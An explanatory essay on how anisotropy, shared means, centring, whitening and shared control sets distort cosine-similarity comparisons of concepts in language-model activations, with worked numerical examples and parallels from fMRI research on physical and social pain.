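Activation vectors in a language model tend to point the same way, which researchers call anisotropy, so even unrelated concepts can have a high cosine similarity. If the vectors pointed in every direction equally often, unrelated concepts would have cosines near zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared random words in the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and found an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine of 0.6 between "fairness" and "loyalty" may therefore be no higher than that between "fairness" and "gardening".

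### The effect of a common mean

Suppose each concept's activation vector is the sum of a mean vector m, the same for all concepts, and a part of length s that is specific to the concept. Suppose also that the specific parts are at right angles to m and to each other, so that the concepts share nothing specific. The dot product of two concept vectors is then |m|², because every other term is zero, and each vector has length √(|m|² + s²). The cosine is therefore

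|m|² / (|m|² + s²)

With |m| = 3 and s = 1, the cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) are an example.

If the specific parts have a cosine of c, the measured cosine is (|m|² + c·s²)/(|m|² + s²). With the same lengths, the measured cosine ranges only from 0.8 to 1 as c goes from −1 to 1. Two concepts whose specific parts have a cosine of 0.5 would score 0.95, barely above the 0.90 of two unrelated concepts.

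This model fits real measurements fairly well. The denominator is the squared length of a typical vector, so the predicted cosine is the square of the ratio between the mean's length and a typical vector's length. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.95 for a language model's representations of 169 combinations of demographic traits. This predicts a cosine of 0.90, which matches the measured median. For GPT-2, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the vectors of each token in the vocabulary and measures how far these averages lie from the overall mean. The typical distance is about 0.8|m| in the early and middle layers and 0.3|m| in the last. Using these distances as s in the formula gives cosines of 0.61 and 0.92, close to Ethayarajh's values. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the distance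 is 0.6 to 0.7|m|, which predicts cosines of about 0.67 to 0.74.

In MLP neurons, the activation function alone can create a common mean. Two long vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero have a cosine near zero. If a ReLU replaces their negative entries with zeros, the cosine rises to about 0.32 (1/π), because no term in the dot product can be negative.

Repeating the measurement does not reveal the problem, because m is the same each time. With |m| = 3 and s = 1, two measurements of one concept would have a cosine similarity of 0.9 even if the specific part were pure noise.

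### A few dominating dimensions

Researchers knew about the common mean before modern language models. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined systems such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. The mean's length was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors, which corresponds to cosines of only 0.03 to 0.25 between unrelated words. After they subtracted the mean, about ten of the 300 directions still held a disproportionate share of the variation, and the top two largely tracked how common a word is.

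Ethayarajh found much stronger anisotropy in models whose vectors depend on context, and corrected for it by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs from every result. This baseline is useful, but since no cosine exceeds 1, the adjusted value cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline. In GPT-2's last layer the baseline is almost 1, so the adjusted similarity between two uses of the same word had to be almost zero. Ethayarajh's conclusion that these vectors are almost maximally specific to their context follows partly from this limit.

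A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so averaging each term over random pairs of tokens shows how much each dimension contributes to the anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this with 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of the model XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed 99.6 percent of it. In GPT-2's last layer, the average was 0.89, and three dimensions contributed 97 percent of it.

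In XLNet's last layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The large value varies a lot between tokens. If it were constant, |m|² would be about 180² = 32,400 and s² about 460, so any two tokens would have a cosine of about 0.99. If a dimension is instead 100 for some tokens and −100 for others, cosines are close to 1 or −1, whatever the rest of the vector contains. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3 percent of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 23 percent after three dimensions were removed. The dominant dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

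Some researchers use the correlation of activations across neurons instead of the cosine. The Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average across neurons. This removes an offset shared equally by all neurons, such as the one a ReLU creates in random vectors. It does not remove a pattern in which some neurons are always higher than others. Suppose four neurons have the common pattern (9, 1, 1, 1), concept A adds 1 to the second neuron, and concept B adds 1 to the third. The resulting vectors, (9, 2, 1, 1) and (9, 1, 2, 1), have a cosine of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.98, even though A and B change different neurons.

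### Massive activations at the first token

The most extreme common components appear at the start of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They count an activation as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median size is 0.2. Even if all the other entries were independent and had a size of 1, two first-token vectors from unrelated texts would have a cosine of 0.9995.

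Massive activations are essential to the model, but they hardly depend on the text and so carry almost no information about what it says. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the same four to their average values instead did not change accuracy.

Massive activations probably arise because attention weights must add up to 1. An attention head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and many heads put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that models did not develop massive activations if they had extra parameters to absorb this surplus attention. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a change to training that suppresses massive activations while the attention sinks remain.

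In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations of Qwen3-4B to a single layer, the seventh. This model adds no special start token, so the first token can be any word, but after the seventh layer the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that if the first token's vector is long enough compared with the others, one direction accounts for almost all of the total squared length of the prompt's token vectors.

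Researchers often represent a text by the average of its token vectors, but including the first token can make the averages of unrelated texts almost identical. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, got a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words this way and had to leave out the first position. Some anisotropy remains even without the first token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between first tokens and still 0.62 between other tokens.

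### Recent measurements

Newer models are still anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured random pairs of tokens in five model families and found average cosine similarities above 0.85 in the middle layers of every model. Some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models reached 0.99 or more. The values typically rose quickly in the early layers and dropped sharply in the last two, so the choice of layer alone can change how similar two concepts appear.

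Code models are also anisotropic. According to *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), the average cosine similarity in each model's least anisotropic layer was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder.

An extreme case is Mamba-130M, which uses a running state, updated at each token, instead of attention. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found an average cosine of 0.9999 between the states for different sentences. A probe for judging from these states whether sentences were grammatical put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, and they conclude that its input was practically constant. But a probe on the same kind of state reached 79 percent accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, so the states did differ in informative ways. A cosine of 0.9999 means that these differences are small compared with what the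 states share, but a suitable probe may still be able to use them.

The mean cosine also varies a lot with the choice of sentences. For averages of Mamba's output vectors, it was 0.45 among ten sentences on unrelated topics and 0.997 among the sentence pairs of a standard similarity benchmark.

Different measures of anisotropy can also rank models differently. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compares the input embeddings of six models, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. GPT-OSS-120B's mean vector had a length of 21.99, against 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B, and the paper describes this as roughly 60 times more anisotropy than in any other model except the small SmolLM2-135M. But the average cosine between GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings was only 0.05, lower than Llama's 0.13 and far lower than SmolLM2's 0.45. Multiplying every vector by 60 would make the mean 60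 times longer but leave all the angles unchanged. If the common-mean formula holds, GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings have a typical length of about 22/√0.05 ≈ 98, more than four times the length of their mean. The long mean therefore reflects the size of the model's embeddings and does not show that unrelated concepts look unusually similar in it.

### Centring and its side effects

The most common correction is centring, which subtracts a mean vector before the comparison. The result depends heavily on which vectors are averaged. If they are only the two unrelated concepts being compared, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), the mean is (3, ½, ½). Subtracting it leaves (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½), whose cosine is −1, so the concepts now look like opposites.

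The same thing happens, less dramatically, with more concepts. After centring on their own mean, K vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length consists of K squared lengths and K(K − 1) dot products between different vectors. If all the centred vectors have length L, then

K·L² + K(K − 1)·L²·(average cosine) = 0

and the average cosine must be −1/(K − 1). This is −0.25 for five concepts, −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for a hundred. A researcher who centres five concepts on their own mean and reports that they are slightly opposed has rediscovered this formula.

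Centring can also remove real overlap between concepts. Suppose that the vectors for five moral concepts are each the sum of the mean m of all text (length 3), a moral component they all share (length 2) and a part specific to that concept (length 1), with all of these at right angles to one another. The raw cosine between any two of the vectors is (9 + 4)/(9 + 4 + 1) = 0.93. Subtracting m, estimated from a wide range of other text, gives 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80, which reflects the shared moral component. Subtracting the mean of the five moral concepts removes that component too and gives −0.25, the same value as if the concepts had nothing in common.

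The mean should therefore come from texts that lack the component of interest but otherwise resemble the concept prompts. If all the concept prompts use a template that the reference texts do not, the template's effect remains after the subtraction and acts as a new common mean. Neuroscientists face the same choice with brain scans. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) describes the common practice of subtracting the average response to all conditions from the response to each one, also called cocktail-blank normalization.

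Centring often helps in practice. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses regression to predict the cosines between words in the hidden layers of several language models. The predictions explained an average of 59 percent of the variance with centring and 50 percent without it.

However, a better overall fit can be misleading. *Readable, Faithful, Used* compared the distances between a model's demographic representations with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of demographic group tested, in one case from 0.46 to 0.38. The comparisons within each type were the ones that mattered for the study, so it did not use centring.

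Centring also leaves other confounds in place. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, a programming language's similarity to English after centring closely followed the average length of its code samples, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder.

### Stronger corrections

Centring, which subtracts the mean, does not help against dimensions that vary a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by checking how well the cosines between words matched human similarity ratings. Centring improved the match in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still determined the cosines.

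Mu and Viswanath's method also removes the top principal components, the directions along which the centred vectors vary most. They suggest removing about one for every hundred dimensions. This improved the match with human ratings by 1.7 points on average across seven sets, although GloVe's score on one set fell from 77.0 to 74.4. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, removing seven components did not help much in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, though removing only one worked better for RoBERTa.

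The top components may also be what the researcher is looking for. If half the prompts are about morality and half about train timetables, the direction of greatest variation is probably the difference between the two topics, and removing it would remove the moral component. Mu and Viswanath calculate their components from the entire vocabulary because components calculated from a single dataset may capture what its texts are about, such as news.

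Standardising each dimension by its mean and standard deviation, much as Wilam did for the Python constructs, stops any single dimension from dominating. It worked best in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, improving the match with human ratings in nearly every layer outside the early layers of BERT. However, a neuron that barely varies, perhaps only because of noise, then counts as much as one with large and meaningful variation. Standardising also treats each dimension separately, so a hundred neurons that rise and fall together still contribute a hundred times to the cosine.

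Whitening removes these correlations too. It rescales the data along each principal component to a variance of 1 by dividing by the square root of that component's variance. If a meaningful component has a variance of 100 and a noisy one has 0.01, whitening shrinks the first tenfold and enlarges the second tenfold. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that in the image–text model CLIP, the leading 95 of 768 directions accounted for 66 percent of the vectors' size before whitening and 12 percent afterwards, which matches their share of the directions. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) limits how much whitening enlarges noisy components by adding a small constant that keeps every variance from getting too close to zero.

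The danger is greatest with few examples. When a researcher whitens n vectors using their own covariance and n is smaller than the number of dimensions, every pair normally has the same cosine, −1/(n − 1), regardless of the data. For example, whitening 500 prompts across the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 layer would give every pair a cosine of −0.002. A similar problem affects probes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found that whitening can make probes rely less on misleading cues, but that they performed poorly when the number of noise dimensions was about equal to the number of training examples.

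Other results for whitening are also mixed. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024), whitening lowered classification accuracy for every model and dataset, by up to 11 points, but improved similarity scores for some models. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied whitening to tests of bias, which measure whether one group of words is closer than another to a set such as pleasant words. In GPT-2, whitening reversed the measured bias in two of the ten tests, with effect sizes going from −0.58 to 0.69 and from −0.54 to 0.81.

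Rank-based measures replace each activation with its position in the order from lowest to highest, so an enormous value counts only as the top rank. They need no reference texts, and they improved the match with human ratings in every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, though often by less than standardising. But ranks preserve any ordering of the neurons that is common to all concepts. If the common pattern is (9, 5, 3, 1), adding 1 to the second neuron for concept A gives (9, 6, 3, 1), and adding 1 to the third for concept B gives (9, 5, 4, 1). Both have the same order, so their rank correlation is 1 despite the difference between A and B.

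Ranking each input's neighbours instead of the neurons avoids this. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in another. Untrained versions of the models scored 0.81 to 0.82 and the trained ones about 0.01, apparently because a few dimensions with very large values dominated the trained models' vectors. On a measure that checks only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, the trained models scored higher, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones.

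### Anisotropy as useful structure

Some researchers object to treating anisotropy as a defect to correct. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, cite evidence that vectors that fall into clear clusters cannot always be spread evenly in all directions, and that training a model to keep or increase its anisotropy can improve its performance. On this view, a large model may simplify its task by concentrating its vectors along a few directions. Removing those directions could remove information about grammar or word frequency, which the model needs and which real concepts may share.

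Bernas and colleagues also propose that anisotropy develops because training mostly strengthens the directions in which activations already vary, so an early imbalance reinforces itself. They tested this in ten models by finding the main directions of variation in early activations and measuring how much of the gradient, the signal that changes the weights during training, lay along them. The gradient was often ten or more times stronger per dimension along these directions than along comparison directions. The effect weakened as training went on. At the last layer of EuroBERT-210m, the ratio fell from 18.6 early on to 1.7 near the end.

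This result is partly expected, because the gradient of a layer's weights is built from the layer's input vectors and so tends to be larger along directions in which the inputs vary more. The experiment supports a self-reinforcing process, but it did not test whether the resulting directions are useful.

Anisotropy can also be useful to the model without being evidence about how two concepts are related. Massive activations are the clearest case. The model fails without them but works just as well when they are replaced with a constant, so subtracting that constant before comparing concepts loses practically nothing. The dominating dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet seem to matter even less, since Timkey and van Schijndel could set them to zero with almost no effect on the models' predictions. The objection to removing anisotropy is stronger for components that vary with the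 text, such as word frequency or a general moral topic, which component removal and whitening suppress.

The disagreement is partly about how to define anisotropy. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, argue that strong anisotropy makes models worse at understanding instructions, but they measure anisotropy as the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along any direction, after subtracting the mean. Vectors that share a large mean and vary equally in all directions would get the lowest possible score, even though the cosines between them could all be 0.9.

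Even a well-corrected cosine is an imperfect measure of how much information two vectors share. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared two representations of a sentence: the average of its token vectors, and the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In Electra, the two were almost orthogonal, yet they performed about equally well on tests of morphology, syntax and meaning. A decoder trained to extract sentence structure from one also worked on the other. In RoBERTa, the two had a high cosine but performed very differently.

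## How does averaging create or hide overlap?

A typical measurement of overlap involves several averages. Researchers average over the token vectors in a sentence, over prompts and, when they borrow questionnaires from psychology, over questionnaire items. They do this to remove variation unrelated to the concept, but averaging can also change how similar two concepts look.

### What researchers average over

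Averaging over tokens, or mean pooling, turns texts of any length into vectors of the same size. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), for example, represents each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B by the average over all its tokens. In Nastase and Merlo's comparison, such averages were most often the best sentence representation on tests of morphology, syntax and meaning, ahead of the special token and a random token.

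Mean pooling loses word order. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured the effect of this loss in DeepSeek-V3. They paired about 2,000 English sentences with partners that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning. They scored how often two sentences that were close neighbours had partners that were also close neighbours, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. When they placed the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, the score was above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the six vectors hid some of this syntactic overlap, lowering the score in every layer, though it stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the word order, averaging raised the score by bringing out the overlap in meaning.

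Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a concept from the contexts it appears in. A sentence about fairness may also be about a cake, a court or a football match, and these details should cancel out over many sentences. The result is usually a difference of means, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines as the average activation vector over prompts that have a property minus the average over prompts that lack it.

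Psychologists average over questionnaire items because the answer to any one item depends on its topic and wording as well as on the trait. Averaging a model's activations over the items of a "fairness" scale follows the same reasoning. But a scale may have only five or ten items, usually with the same instructions. Rerunning them in a different order adds no new topics, so the average still contains much that is specific to those items.

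### Why averages look more alike than single prompts

Suppose the activation vector for prompt i about concept A is

m + a + eᵢ

where m is the common mean, a is specific to the concept and eᵢ is specific to the prompt. For concept B it is m + b + fᵢ. Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to each other, so that A and B share only m. Averaging n prompts leaves m and a unchanged. The prompt parts add up to a vector with squared length n·|e|², and dividing the sum by n divides its squared length by n², which leaves |e|²/n. If a and b are equally long, and the prompt parts are too, the cosine between the two averages is

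|m|² / (|m|² + |a|² + |e|²/n)

If each average is taken over n prompts, and the squared lengths are 1 for the mean, 1 for the concept part a and 8 for the prompt part, then averages for two different concepts have a cosine of 1/(2 + 8/n), because they share only the mean. Two averages for the same concept, from different prompts, also share a, so their cosine is 2/(2 + 8/n).

| Prompts averaged | Two unrelated concepts | One concept measured twice |
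|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The cosine between the unrelated concepts rises from 0.10 to 0.48 because averaging reduces the noise that hid their common mean, m, so the rise is not evidence that the concepts themselves are related. Correcting for attenuation has the same problem, since dividing 0.33 by the reliability of 0.67 gives 0.50, which also reflects only m. Averaging is safe if m is subtracted first. The cosine for the unrelated concepts is then 0 at every n, while the cosine for one concept measured twice still rises from 0.11 with one prompt to 0.50 with eight.

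If m is not removed, concepts with more prompts look more similar to every other concept. The cosine between two concepts is 0.33 when each has eight prompts, but 0.40 when one of them has 80 instead.

The same applies to tokens, which makes mean-pooled cosines depend on text length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the expected cosine for texts of p and q tokens as approximately

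1 / √((1 + ρ/p)(1 + ρ/q))

where ρ is the squared length of a token's own part divided by that of the common mean. They checked this on random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, a mean of length 10 and noise of variance 1 in each dimension, so ρ is about 41. With these values the formula gives 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens and 0.88 for two texts of 300, although the texts have no content at all.

Mitra and Kumar then examined 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They measured how much closer Python was to the other languages than those languages were to each other. In four code models, the ratio between the shortest and longest solution explained 52 to 75 percent of the variation in this measure. They conclude that Python looks central because its programs are short. But under their formula, shorter texts have lower cosines, so short programs should make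 Python look less central. The formula does predict their finding that Python looks closer on problems where the solutions are more equal in length. Length can therefore explain why Python's closeness varies between problems, but not why Python would come out closest overall.

The length effect was weaker in ordinary language. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23 percent of the variance in the cosines between English sentences and their French translations, and 33 percent for German. One reason may be that the formula treats tokens as independent, but the tokens of a real sentence share a context that doesn't average out.

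### Two concepts with one control

Subtracting the average of a control set removes m. But if both concepts use the same control set, its peculiarities enter both difference vectors. This produces the correlation of 0.5 between pure-noise differences that shuffling can reveal. To see why, let a, b and c be the averages for concept A, concept B and the control, all unrelated noise of equal length. Multiplying out the dot product of the differences gives

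(a − c)·(b − c) = a·b − a·c − c·b + |c|²

The first three terms average to zero, which leaves |c|². Each difference has a squared length of 2|c|², so the expected cosine is 1/2. For example, if a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), the differences a − c and b − c are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine is 1/2. With separate controls c₁ and c₂, every term in the dot product averages to zero, so the expected cosine is 0.

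The effect is weaker but still present when the concepts are real. In the example with squared lengths of 1, 1 and 8, suppose the researcher averages eight prompts for each of two concepts and subtracts the same eight-prompt control average from both. The control average's noise has a squared length of 8/8 = 1. Each difference vector then has a squared length of 3, with 1 from the concept, 1 from its own noise and 1 from the control's noise. Because the two vectors share only the control's noise, their cosine is 1/3, the same as before the subtraction.

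A larger control set reduces the overlap created by subtracting the same control average from every concept. For pure noise, with n prompts per concept and N in the control, the expected cosine between two concept vectors is n/(n + N). *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average of 100 baseline words from the vector for a single word or phrase, so the shared control contributes about 0.01. *Detecting the Disturbance* uses 50 baseline words for its simple concepts, which gives 0.02. For complex concepts, with 20 positive examples each, it uses a separate set of 20 negative examples per concept. Sharing one set of 20 across concepts would have given 0.5.

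Adding more control prompts does not remove a consistent difference between the control and both concepts, such as a template that only the concept prompts use. Splitting the control texts at random and giving each concept its own half removes the shared noise but not this difference. Centring the activations beforehand does not remove it either, because any constant offset cancels in a difference of two means, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out. The best remedy is a separate control for each concept, matched to that concept's prompts in style, length and topic.

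*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this effect in the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. As a check on a study of moral concepts, it trained linear probes to separate sentences with a marked property from neutral ones, for six properties with little in common: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When all six probes used the same 40 neutral statements, their directions had an average cosine of 0.53. When each marked sentence had its own matched neutral sentence, the average was 0.013. The probes reached perfect accuracy in both designs, so the overlap could not be detected from accuracy. The matched design removes both noise and any consistent difference, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the 0.53.

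A shared control may also affect results for emotions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) computed a direction for each of four emotions by subtracting the average for neutral speech from the averages for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech. Building the directions from separate groups of speakers reduced the similarity between emotions by roughly a third, which Kuli attributes to the speakers' voices. The split presumably also gave each direction its own neutral recordings, so part of the drop could come from the control. Even after the split, the anger direction from one group had a cosine of 0.60 with the other group's surprise direction and only 0.65 with its anger direction. But a probe could tell angry, happy and surprised recordings apart with 66 to 68 percent accuracy in two of the layers Kuli used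 for steering, against 33 percent for guessing, so the recordings differ in ways that hardly affect the cosines between their averages.

Biologists have the same problem. Programs that predict how altering a gene changes a cell's activity often scored worse than simply guessing the average of all altered cells. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a score that correlates the predicted change with the measured change, both relative to the same unaltered control cells. In 10,000 simulated datasets, the average tended to score higher when the control cells were more biased (r = 0.54) and lower when there were more of them (r = −0.48). Mejia and colleagues propose measuring change from the average of all altered cells instead. This works well with hundreds of altered genes, but with five concepts it would mean centring them on their own mean, which forces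 their average cosine to −0.25.

Overlapping controls can also hide similarity. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, describes both effects in comparisons of faces and text. Including objects in both control sets pushes the two results towards a positive correlation. Including text in the control for faces and faces in the control for text pushes them towards a negative one. If a researcher takes three unrelated noise averages and subtracts from each the mean of the other two, the expected cosine between any two of the resulting differences is −0.5.

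Subtracting the same vector from both sides of a comparison can create overlap even without a control set. Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both an English sentence and its English paraphrase, expecting to remove their shared meaning. In the early layers, the English vectors had almost no component along the Spanish one, so the subtraction added a shared component and sharply raised their similarity. Removing only each vector's projection onto the Spanish direction avoided the problem. In the example above, a and b have no component along c, so removing their projections onto c leaves them orthogonal.

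### The prompts behind a mean

A neuron might output 5 on any prompt that mentions a hospital and 0 on all others. If a tenth of the prompts for "care" and a tenth of those for "fear" mention hospitals, and no control prompts do, the neuron averages 0.5 for each concept and 0 for the control. It therefore looks selective for both and counts towards their overlap, though it represents neither.

A significance test will not reveal this error. The neuron's outputs on the "care" prompts have a standard deviation of 1.5, so with 100 prompts the standard error is 0.15 and the average is 3.3 standard errors above zero. With 1,000 prompts of the same kind, the average would be more than 10 standard errors above zero, so collecting more of them makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

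Plotting the neuron's outputs across prompts shows the difference. A neuron that responds weakly to every "care" prompt might have outputs clustered around 0.5, whereas the hospital neuron has a median of 0 and a few outputs of 5. The plot can also show responses that the mean hides. A gated neuron that outputs 3 for fair treatment and −3 for unfair treatment averages zero over a balanced set of prompts about fairness, even though it responds to all of them. If it also outputs 3 for loyalty and −3 for betrayal, comparing means won't show that fairness and loyalty share the neuron.

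*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) provides a similar check for directions. It calculates the cosine between each prompt pair's difference vector and the average difference. If a tenth of the pairs produced the whole direction, most of these cosines would be near zero. Unlike the average difference, the cosines depend on how the prompts are paired, so the pairs need to be well matched. The topics that *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) lists for one mean-difference vector range from immune signalling to fuel consumption in heavy traffic, which illustrates how mixed an average can be.

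A researcher who suspects that the neuron is responding to hospitals can find out by comparing prompts with and without hospitals separately. The neuron outputs 0 for care, fear and control prompts without a hospital, and 5 for all three types with one, including some new prompts written for the control. The apparent selectivity therefore disappears within each group. It is harder to think of hospitals as the explanation, and reading the prompts with the highest activations is a good way to start.

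Held-out prompts will reveal that the overlap is spurious only if they change the setting, for example to schools or farms. New prompts written the same way will mention hospitals just as often, so the result will replicate.

The most selective of many thousands of neurons will look selective partly by luck, and ordinary held-out prompts are still useful for checking this. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, scored the most selective neurons by d′, the difference between two averages divided by the spread. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the prompts used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, the new value was lower than that of the pseudo-concepts used as a chance baseline.

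### Physical pain and social rejection in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar problem for more than a decade. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons. If one group of neurons in a voxel responds to pain and another to rejection, the voxel responds to both.

Patterns across several voxels can sometimes distinguish pain from rejection. Suppose pain neurons make up 60 percent of the responsive neurons in one voxel and 40 percent in another, with rejection neurons making up the rest. Pain then produces the pattern (6, 4) and rejection produces (4, 6). Both voxels are active in both cases, and the cosine similarity between the patterns is 0.92, but a classifier can learn to tell them apart.

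*Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011) reported that areas involved in the sensory side of physical pain also became active when people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up looked at a photograph of their ex-partner. *The Neural Bases of Social Pain* (Eisenberger, 2012) reviewed evidence for the broader theory that social attachment came to use the pain system as it evolved.

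Woo, Koban and colleagues re-examined the idea in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (2014), using scans from 60 participants. The 2011 paper was based on scans from 40 of them. Each participant felt painful heat and harmless warmth on the forearm, and saw photographs of an ex-partner and a friend, so pain and rejection had separate controls. The researchers trained one classifier to recognise pain and another to recognise rejection, and tested both on people left out of the training. The pain classifier distinguished heat from warmth with 92 percent accuracy, and the rejection classifier distinguished ex-partner from friend with 80 percent. Each scored 59 percent on the other's task, which was not significantly better than guessing.

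Part of this separation was built in, because each classifier was also trained to reject examples of the other experience. In a more convincing second analysis, Woo and colleagues looked within the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region central to the shared-pain theory, and trained each classifier only against its own control, so it could use any response common to pain and rejection. The classifiers reached 85 and 71 percent accuracy on their own tasks and 50 to 51 percent on each other's. The patterns transferred in some other brain regions, including the striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex, but not in the main pain-processing regions.

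Woo and colleagues, who included members of the 2011 team, changed their earlier interpretation and attributed the change to the method of analysis, not to the 20 extra participants. They add that reliably different fMRI patterns imply different neural activity, but similar patterns can come from different neurons because fMRI blurs the activity of many neurons together.

The claim that social and physical pain overlap in the brain survived in a more limited form. In *Why Social Pain Can Live on*, Meyer, Williams and Eisenberger (2015) still describe overlapping activity in regions linked to the unpleasantness of pain, but they found that reliving social pain engaged those regions more, while reliving physical pain engaged sensory regions more. *Words hurt* (2023) also describes social and physical pain as partly sharing neural substrates.

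Researchers also dispute what activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate means. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* recounts how researchers analyzed a large database of imaging studies and concluded that the region was selective for pain. Critics then classified the same studies by hand and found that a study reporting activation there had a 12 percent probability of being about pain. The probability was the same for emotion and for memory, and it was 19 percent for attention. Activity in a region that responds to so many things is weak evidence of a specific link between any two experiences, much like activity in the "always on" neurons of a language model.

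Pattern analysis does not always separate the conditions it compares. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) found similar brain patterns when people watched injuries to limbs and when they watched faces in pain. By contrast, *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) reported separable patterns for feeling pain and observing it.

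### Averages that isolate syntax and meaning

Averaging can also separate properties that overlap in single prompts, if the averaged sentences share one property and vary in the rest. Acevedo and colleagues calculated a syntax centroid for each sentence by averaging sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings. They calculated a meaning centroid by averaging the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Neither average included the sentence itself, and the meaning centroid also excluded its English paraphrase. They then removed the sentence's projection onto one centroid or the other and tested what information remained.

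A linear classifier identified a sentence's part-of-speech sequence with 85 percent accuracy in the best layer. Removing the syntax centroid lowered accuracy to 10 percent, while removing the centroid of a randomly chosen sequence lowered it only to 81 percent. Every centroid contains the common mean, so if removing any centroid had caused a large drop, the drop would have been little evidence about syntax.

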